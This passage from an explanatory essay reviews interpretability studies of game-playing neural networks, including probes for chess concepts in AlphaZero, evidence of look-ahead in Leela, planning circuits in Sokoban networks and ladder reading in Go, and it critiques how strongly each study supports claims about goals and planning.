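as close as possible to the right answers. For a concept that is a quantity, such as a score for king safety, they fit **w**ᵀ**z** + *b* directly. The network itself doesn't change. Finally, they test the probe on new positions.

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero using positions from 100,000 human games. They took many of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. A probe's score is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

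A high probe score doesn't by itself show that the network has computed the concept, because the input already contains the answer and processing can only make it easier to use. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an image and its encrypted copy, which contain the same information, though the copy is much harder for people to understand. The probe therefore has to be simple, or it could learn to compute queen captures itself.

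McGrath and colleagues also compared the probes' scores with three controls. They trained some probes directly on the input, to measure how much a simple model can read without any network. They trained others on the untrained network, because even a random network spreads the input over far more numbers, and this alone can make a concept easier to pick out. They trained a third set on random labels, to check whether having 16,384 adjustable weights was enough for a probe to score well. These probes scored zero on new positions.

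Low scores are hard to interpret too. To stop the probes from memorizing their training positions, the researchers used a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If the network marked the square of any queen that a player could capture, this penalty could limit the probe to the few squares where queens are most often in danger. The probe would then score below 1 even though the network had the whole concept.

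### When chess concepts become readable in AlphaZero

Probes could barely read many concepts from the input, or from the network before about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe scores rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off by about layer 10. King safety became readable at around the same point in training. From 64,000 steps on, a probe at layer 10 explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score, although AlphaZero had never received a Stockfish score or seen a human game.

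The probe for "can capture the opponent's queen" did well, and its score rose gradually over the first layers of the trained network. The rise is gradual because each processing step combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the other. The probe can detect captures from nearby in earlier layers than long-range captures, as we would expect if the network works out which pieces can reach the queen.

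Stockfish's general score for threats was harder to read from the network. It was easiest to read in an early layer, and much harder in later ones. The score combines the threats on the board with Stockfish's judgement of how serious each one is, and AlphaZero may weigh them differently. The drop in later layers suggests that the network uses threats as an intermediate step and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a simple probe can't read. By contrast, a threat of immediate checkmate became easier to read all the way through the network, which is relevant to whether such networks look ahead.

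There is also evidence, not based on probes, that the network represents how the queen moves. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure how each number in the network varied with the placement of the pieces. In the first layer, some numbers rose when either a bishop or a queen stood on a certain square, and others when either a rook or a queen did. The input encodes bishops, rooks and queens separately, so it doesn't supply this grouping. A queen moves along diagonals like a bishop and along ranks and files like a rook, so the network seems to have learned to group pieces by how they move. This supports the claim that it has the concept of a queen in the second sense, knowing how the piece moves.

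One of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps often misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces in exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps judged material well. The later version won all 100 games between the two. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought the main improvement was in king safety. This order matches what the researchers found inside the network, so the concepts became readable at about the time the program began to play as if it had them.

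That agreement is still a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues stress. A probe's success doesn't show whether it detects the concept itself or something that usually accompanies it. The network also may not use the information the probe detects. For example, Stockfish's "imbalance" score adjusts for the particular mix of pieces each side has. A probe can read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the score contributes almost nothing to predicting the value estimate.

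Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing the concept and seeing what happens, which is awkward in chess. Suppose a queen is in danger and can't move because it is shielding its king. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so the experiment would change two things at once. Researchers could alter the network's activity instead, but that might put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output could then be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues discussed this kind of experiment but did not run it.

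### A value for the queen that nobody wrote down

To estimate what each piece is worth to AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues set the internal activity aside and fitted a formula to the value network's output:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\right).$$

Here *d_Q* is the number of queens the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other differences are defined the same way for pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of AlphaZero's estimate. The researchers chose the weights that brought the formula closest to that estimate over 100,000 positions, then divided each weight by the pawn's.

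Suppose the fit gave a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, and *b* was zero (these numbers are invented). With one extra pawn, the formula gives tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, a slight advantage. With an extra queen, it gives tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.95, nearly a certain win. Dividing the queen's weight by the pawn's makes a queen worth 9 pawns.

After 128,000 training steps in the real experiment, the weights had moved close to the customary values, in which a queen is worth 9 pawns. This happened in three separate training runs. In a second formula, based on Stockfish's scores instead of piece counts, material and space began to matter at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 steps, and mattered little until 32,000. The 2021 version of the study dated the first use of material to 16,000 steps, but according to both versions, the network gained most of its knowledge of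 material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had already estimated piece values from AlphaZero's games. They trained it on ordinary chess and on nine versions with one rule changed, then had each trained program play 10,000 fast games against itself. The article *Chess piece relative value* gives their values for ordinary chess as 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The values differed under other rules, as one would expect, since a rule that changes how pieces move also changes how much they help a player win.

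AlphaZero need not have the queen's value of 9.5 stored anywhere, since even games played with random moves yield a value for the queen. The chess.com blog post *True Piece Values; or, Chess Played Randomly* reports 50,000 such games for each piece removed from the starting position. About 85% were draws, but White scored 52.1% when Black started without a queen, compared with 50.4% when Black started without a particular pawn. Measured by how far White's score rises above 50%, a queen is worth five or six pawns, a value that comes entirely from the rules of chess.

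A value calculated from games therefore describes what tends to happen when one side lacks a queen. McGrath and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about the network, because it describes the network's own estimates. On average, these change as if the network were counting a queen as about nine pawns. But the network may not calculate that value, just as an economist could derive a price per square metre from the valuations of an estate agent who judges houses by walking through them, even if the agent had never worked one out.

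The probes give the best evidence that AlphaZero's network computes something like a material total. A count of one player's pieces is easy to read at every layer, including the input. The difference between the two sides' totals is readable only after training, and is easier to read in deeper layers. Since these probes can use only a small part of the network's activity, McGrath and colleagues infer that the network encodes the material difference in relatively few numbers. This supports the third sense, estimating the queen's worth, better than the fitted weights do, but it doesn't show that the value estimate depends on those numbers.

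The network can't be giving the queen a fixed value that the program always tries to keep. One of Tomašev and colleagues' versions of chess let players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in about half of its games. It mostly captured pawns, but 1% of the pieces it captured this way were its own queens. Most of these queen captures were unnecessary and happened in positions it was already winning. Its training gave it no reason to win quickly, so it lost nothing by giving up a queen it no longer needed.

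### Does search use a concept before the network has it?

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex. They used probes to find what information the network contains and tests of play to find what the program can do. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. As in Go, all the pieces of one colour are alike, so the input doesn't mark any of the patterns that human players care about. The network even has to learn which cells touch.

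The simplest such pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour don't touch, but filling either of two empty cells would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the link is safe. Lovering and colleagues studied nine patterns and made 2,500 boards for each, some with the pattern and some without.

As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the result. The rearranged boards contain all the original information but mean nothing in Hex. If a probe does much better on the real boards, the network must be responding to something about the game. The program passed this check for most of the patterns.

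The tests of play used 100 boards for each useful pattern. On each board, the program would win if it gave the right replies and lose otherwise. On a board with a bridge, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other. By the end of training, the program could use all the useful patterns to win.

The program began to improve on these tests before the probes began to improve. With search, it also passed them earlier in training than its policy network did alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as training makes the network imitate the search. The network could instead have learned the patterns first, by predicting who would win, and the search could then have benefited.

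The order seems well supported. When play first improved, the network had not even learned which cells were neighbours, so it is hard to see how it could have had a state for the bridge. But saying that the search "uses the concept" goes too far. On these boards one wrong reply loses, and a search that looks far enough ahead can find the right reply by trying the alternatives, without the concept of a bridge. The search in the invented chess position likewise didn't need the concept of winning a queen. In the study, the program made the moves that a player with the concept would make before its network represented the concept. If the same is true of chess, AlphaZero's search was winning queens before its network had any state that represented the opportunity.

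Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the network plays the wrong move on a particular board when it misreads that board, so they show only a correlation between the patterns and the program's play. They acknowledge another weakness, that all their boards for the useful patterns might only test whether the network can stop an opponent who is about to win.

The program was much worse at avoiding dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Even at the end of training, it wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. Like AlphaZero's captures of its own queens, these moves don't change the result of a game that is already decided. Training on results alone does little to teach a network a concept that only makes play tidier.

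A program can also play very well with only a partial grasp of a concept that matters. ELF OpenGo, a Go program of the same type, only partly mastered ladders, according to an analysis that Lovering and colleagues cite. Strong play in Go is therefore weak evidence that a network has the human idea of a ladder.

### Strategic concepts in a network trained on Stockfish's estimates

AlphaZero and the Hex program learned by playing against themselves, but Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched this network for six human strategic concepts, including control of the center and outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away.

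Lomasov and colleagues' probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, and that the network plays well by moving away from human ideas.

There are simpler explanations for the drop. McGrath and colleagues saw threats fade from AlphaZero's later layers and suggested that the network had already used them. A layer close to the output may encode that a move is good without encoding why. Lomasov and colleagues also report no probes on an untrained network or on random labels. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the 85% reflects the network's processing and how much a probe could have read directly from the position.

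They then tested the same probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorized openings useless. If the network had a general concept of an outpost, a probe trained on ordinary positions should still find it. Experts labelled 240 positions for the test, 40 for each concept.

| Concept (sparse linear probe) | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
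| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper overstates this drop as 10 to 20%. Across all six concepts and three types of probe, the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points and average under 8. Most of the accuracy above guessing therefore remains, at least for the probes in the table. The paper takes the drop as a sign that the network memorized patterns instead of learning concepts. But the researchers trained the probes only on ordinary chess, so the probes may have relied on features that accompany outposts in ordinary games, even if the network's own concept was more general.

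None of the six concepts concerns the queen, so the study doesn't directly support any of the four senses. It does suggest a further test of McGrath and colleagues' queen probe, which they tested only on positions from ordinary human games. If the probe worked equally well on Chess960 positions, there would be better evidence that the network has a general way to recognize when a player can capture the queen.

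### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

All of these probes look for ideas that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from the program's search. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction **v** in the network's activity that satisfied

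$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here **z**⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activity along a worse one. The first part keeps the direction simple by making most of its entries zero. The condition requires whatever the direction measures to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

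This method produces many directions, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted each direction. They kept the direction only if the weaker version did not already know the idea and got better at new positions of the same kind, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of those left, because the network's activity on human games could account for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's games.

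In the last test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
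| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is modest evidence that the directions correspond to ideas people can learn. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and the study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions to test this. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. That is better evidence that a direction picks out positions with something in common, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the direction to choose its moves, because the researchers used the direction only to select examples.

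In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour makes Black advance the pawn, which weakens the protection around the black king. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 by the usual count, and still has the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. Whatever the network has learned about the queen's worth, the position of a single pawn can determine whether the program gives the queen up.

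### Is winning the queen a target inside the network?

The fourth sense, having "win the queen" as a target connected with winning the game, has the weakest support. The probe for queen captures shows that AlphaZero's network contains the information that a capture is possible, but winning the queen is a target only if the capture also counts in favor of a move or position.

McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's total score from the activity in AlphaZero's network, then looked at the positions where its predictions were furthest off. In twelve of these, the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rule leaves captures to its search, so it still counts a queen that is about to be taken, while the activity in AlphaZero's network apparently already reflects the loss. This was the first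 concept and layer the researchers examined in this way, so they did not pick it for being impressive. But twelve positions are few, and they were selected because the probe failed on them.

In another analysis, McGrath and colleagues had an algorithm summarize the network's activity without telling it what to look for. One of the patterns it found seems to highlight squares where the player to move has a good move, and in one position it marks the square of an undefended enemy queen. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a target. But the pattern also marks other kinds of good moves, so it may represent good moves in general rather than winning the queen. The researchers say that such interpretations need testing, ideally by changing the input.

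Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's plans serve the aim of winning through instrumental goals, such as capturing a particular piece. But this is an assumption behind their method, which searches for what the better lines of play have in common. If activity along a direction in the network grows stronger as White gets closer to capturing the queen, that direction could represent the capture as a goal, or it could just reflect White's improving position. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities only by altering activity along that direction, which Schut and colleagues did not do.

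## Whether networks look ahead without a search program

A single-pass network might sacrifice its queen because it has worked out that checkmate follows, or because the position resembles others in which such sacrifices succeeded. The move is the same in both cases, but the network predicts where its moves lead only in the first. To have a goal under Ngo and colleagues' definition, it must make such predictions and also favor a particular outcome.

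Probes alone can't separate the two cases, so several research groups have altered the activity inside game-playing networks to see which information the choice of move depends on.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, running without search. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the middle layers might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

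They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count both players' moves in one sequence, so the "third move" is the player's second, after the opponent's reply. To find puzzles that simple patterns wouldn't solve, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less and the large one gave each at least 50%. To make sure the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, they also required the small network to give it at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

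In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the position so that this move is no longer good, run the network on the changed position, and save its internal activity.
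3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with those saved from the changed position.

If the probability of the correct move falls, the replaced numbers carried information the network was using. The change in step 2 might be an extra pawn or a piece on a different square. The researchers picked changes that pushed the large network's probability for the move below 10% but hardly affected the small network, so the difference should depend on something beyond shallow patterns.

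They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability *p* is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle. They excluded the square that differs between the two positions and the square where the first move lands, since both matter for obvious reasons. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

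The information on h4 must reach g6, where the network scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries it there. A single number sets the strength of the head's link from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, cutting the single link reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must have other ways to use the later move.

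Another experiment tested whether the network computes what the third move would achieve. Like the heads in Monroe and Chalmers's models, many of Leela's attention heads follow the movement of one kind of piece. In the example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing information out of h4, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move to h4 but should have had trouble computing what a rook there would attack. In 60% of the puzzles, this kind of intervention reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

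This seems to be the best evidence of look-ahead in the study. Patching h4 could also do harm if the network had learned the whole combination as one pattern that includes h4. But it is harder to see why such a pattern would depend on where a rook could go from a square the rook hasn't reached yet.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. Given the first move's landing square *t*₁, it assigns each square *y* the probability

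$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}+c\right).$$

Here **h** is the network's activity on a square, *U*, *V* and *c* are the probe's learned parameters, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe found the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe found it only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the line by itself. But a probe might also score well on a trained network that recognized common combinations, which would have been a harder comparison.

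### What the choice of puzzles rules out

The selection makes it unlikely that very simple patterns explain the results, because a network that relied on them should have done better on these puzzles. It doesn't rule out subtler patterns, because the large network has about 280 times as many parameters as the small one and could store many patterns that the small one can't.

The 22,500 puzzles are only 2.5% of the original set. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the results can't show how often it does in ordinary games. Even when look-ahead occurs, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override it.

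In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, and the single link in layer 12 mattered less in those puzzles than the rest of its attention head. The mechanism may therefore be partly specialized for sacrifices.

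Because the researchers chose puzzles with an obvious reply, they could follow one line of play without asking whether Leela compares it with others. They call what they found look-ahead and leave open whether the network searches. A contributor to the discussion of *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* doubts that there is a clear boundary between pattern recognition and reasoning, and prefers to ask how the network's processing is structured.

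### Longer lines and second choices

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but still did better than on a random network. The seventh move is therefore at the limit of what Cruz could detect, and the network may make little use of information that far ahead.

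Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere. The head seemed to respond to this sequence both at the start of the line and two or four moves later, which suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism at different depths. But when the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect, which leaves much of the process unexplained.

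To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network must therefore hold information about later moves in both lines, which Cruz takes as evidence that it considers alternatives.

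It is weaker evidence that the network compares the outcomes of the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. Two separate processes, each supporting its own first move, would give the same result. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### How a plan forms in Sokoban

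Researchers understand planning inside a network better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without giving them a search program or a model of what each move does. Their best-known design has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its internal activity from one move to the next. A network of this kind solved 99% of new levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on. Such networks also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they were made to stand still for a few steps at the start, as one would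 expect if they used the time to plan.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behavior, much as Dennett does with goals. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning procedure almost perfectly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of extra computing time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones.

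Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, under which a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

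The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route wouldn't work. The researchers describe these examples as qualitative evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They also found that the predicted routes became more accurate during extra thinking time before the player's first move.

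To test whether the plans affect behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route where that route began. When they did this at the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they used random directions in place of the probe's. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The changes redirected whole sequences of moves, so the network was evidently using the information the probes had found.

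Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a network with the same design. The network keeps 96 numbers for each square. Each number plays the same role on every square, and the researchers call its values across all the squares a channel. In 59 of the channels, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the player or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel is high on the next two. Some channels store moves for later, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

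The network starts a plan by raising the values in the path channels next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that stop the path.

The same weights let the network drop a plan. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes from a box remain, each suppresses the other, and soon only the one with slightly higher numbers is left. In one level, when the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

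Several tests support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Erasing only as many path channels as there were other channels still reduced it by 41.3%. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They found similar weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

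### A Go network that reads ladders

A move can depend on something far ahead without the network representing the moves in between. Ladders in Go are an example. A ladder normally ends in capture at the edge of the board, but the defender can escape if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in its path.

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program (not Leela Chess Zero), gets no ladder information in its input. Experimenters showed its policy network 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. On average, the network gave the ladder's next move a probability of about 40% without the breaker and 3% with it. A person would get this right by following the chase across the board or by checking whether a stone lies along its path.

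Activation patching suggested that the network does something like the second. It keeps 256 numbers for each point of the board. Replacing one of these at every point, in the first five layers, produced 79.9% of the difference that a ladder breaker makes. Replacing the next most important number produced only 15.7%. When the experimenters moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the first number hardly changed, so it seems to register a stone in a certain place whether or not a ladder is heading there.

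The network was also much less accurate at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than usual. A procedure that followed the chase move by move should be less sensitive to starting length. Later layers must still detect the ladder and combine that with the information about the breaker, and the experimenters didn't work out how. But they found no representation of a future move, and the rule "don't start a ladder toward an enemy stone" would explain most of the behavior. On this evidence, the network avoids bad ladders by something closer to a heuristic than to look-ahead.

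### Moves, outcomes and ends

The experiments on Leela Chess Zero found information in the network about where a piece will land and, apparently, what it could do from there. There is less evidence that the network holds information about outcomes. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that don't, so something in the network seems to distinguish the two kinds of line. But neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues identified a state that means "this line wins" and showed that the first move depends on it.

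If the activity on h4 indicated only that a move there was strong, passing it back to g6 could be enough to make the network more likely to choose the knight sacrifice. The network would then look ahead in the sense of using a later move to choose an earlier one, without representing the checkmate that makes the later move strong.

Suppose the third move of a line captures the queen. Patching the network's activity on that square might show that the first move depends on the capture, but the network could be responding to the queen, to a good move of any kind, or to the better position afterwards. To test whether the queen matters, researchers could alter the activity so that the network represents the captured piece as a knight. They would also need to test lines in which winning the queen loses the game, as in Légal's mate, to see whether the capture stops supporting the first move.

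The Sokoban network comes closer to choosing its moves to reach a goal. It builds its plans partly by starting at the target squares and working backward until it reaches a box. AlphaZero's search never works backward from a queen in this way. If a chess network started from capturing the queen and worked back to the moves that make the capture possible, there would be a strong case that the capture was its goal.

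The Sokoban networks had much more help learning the value of a box on a target than AlphaZero has learning the value of a queen. Guez and colleagues gave the network 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and the later studies used similar training. AlphaZero has to learn the queen's value from game results alone.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned value function. In their view, the numbers in the path channels also estimate how good each step is, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the option with the highest number. This is a reasonable description of how the network chooses between routes, but it fits less easily with the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That definition requires an explicitly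 represented objective, and here the same numbers both represent the plan and are supposed to score it.

Training penalized the player for every step, and the network prefers short routes, but its path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses a short route because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers could make it choose the longer of two routes by interfering with this process. The network represents its route explicitly, but its preference for short routes is implicit in how quickly paths spread.

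## What programs do when a usual means stops leading to a win

In Légal's mate, taking the queen loses, so the position distinguishes a player who takes queens only as a means to winning from one who takes them out of habit. Ordinary games rarely show the difference, because taking the queen usually helps a player win. Experimenters therefore look for positions where the usual means fails and check whether the program plays something else.

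Persisting with a means that has stopped working is evidence of a habit only if the program also had the information to detect the failure. Someone who hasn't heard that the shop is out of chocolate will still pick up the car keys to go and buy some, but this doesn't show that they want the keys for their own sake.

The most detailed evidence from chess is about safe play rather than queens. Keeping the king and other pieces out of danger usually helps a player win, but sometimes the only winning move sacrifices a piece.

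### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the Leela policy network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. To see which move the network would rank highest if it stopped early, they switched off everything the later layers add and passed the activity on all 64 squares to the network's normal output. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

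The early layers play badly in a recognizable way. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate. The lens shows the network favoring queen moves at the input, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move. It selects the knight sacrifice only at the final output. When the researchers played the layers against each other, the middle ones had ratings of around 1000, the second-to-last layer reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268.

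In many other puzzles, some layer prefers the winning move but the final output doesn't. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could finish the combination once it was started, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played.

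In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the winning line. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to check whether the look-ahead had failed. Altering the activity on the square where the player's next piece would land still had an unusually large effect on the first move. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single attention link that carries this information back had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that link lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The effects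 were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move had less probability to lose.

So the network contained information about the continuation that favored the right move, but something else outweighed it, usually at the very end. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the network's first choice just before the last step of the last layer.

### Steering the network away from caution

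The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they took scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as the one for king safety, and asked how much the network's moves would change each score on average:

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

Here *c*(*s*) is the score in the current position, *c*(*s_m*) is the score after move *m*, and π(*m*) is that move's probability. Suppose a quiet move with probability 0.7 raises king safety by 20 points, and a sacrifice with probability 0.3 lowers it by 30. Then Δ*c* = 14 − 9 = 5. Swapping the probabilities gives Δ*c* = 6 − 21 = −15. In the real network, the early and middle layers leaned towards attacking moves. The later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

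That shift might only accompany the lost solutions without causing them, so the researchers used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's internal activity to change what it prefers. They took 10,000 positions from games between chess programs and calculated which small change in the activity at a given layer would most increase Δ*c*. Averaging these changes gave one direction **v** of 768 numbers. While the network worked on a puzzle, they changed the activity **h** on every square to

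$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, n\, \mathbf{v},$$

where *n* is the usual size of the activity at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α steers against the concept.

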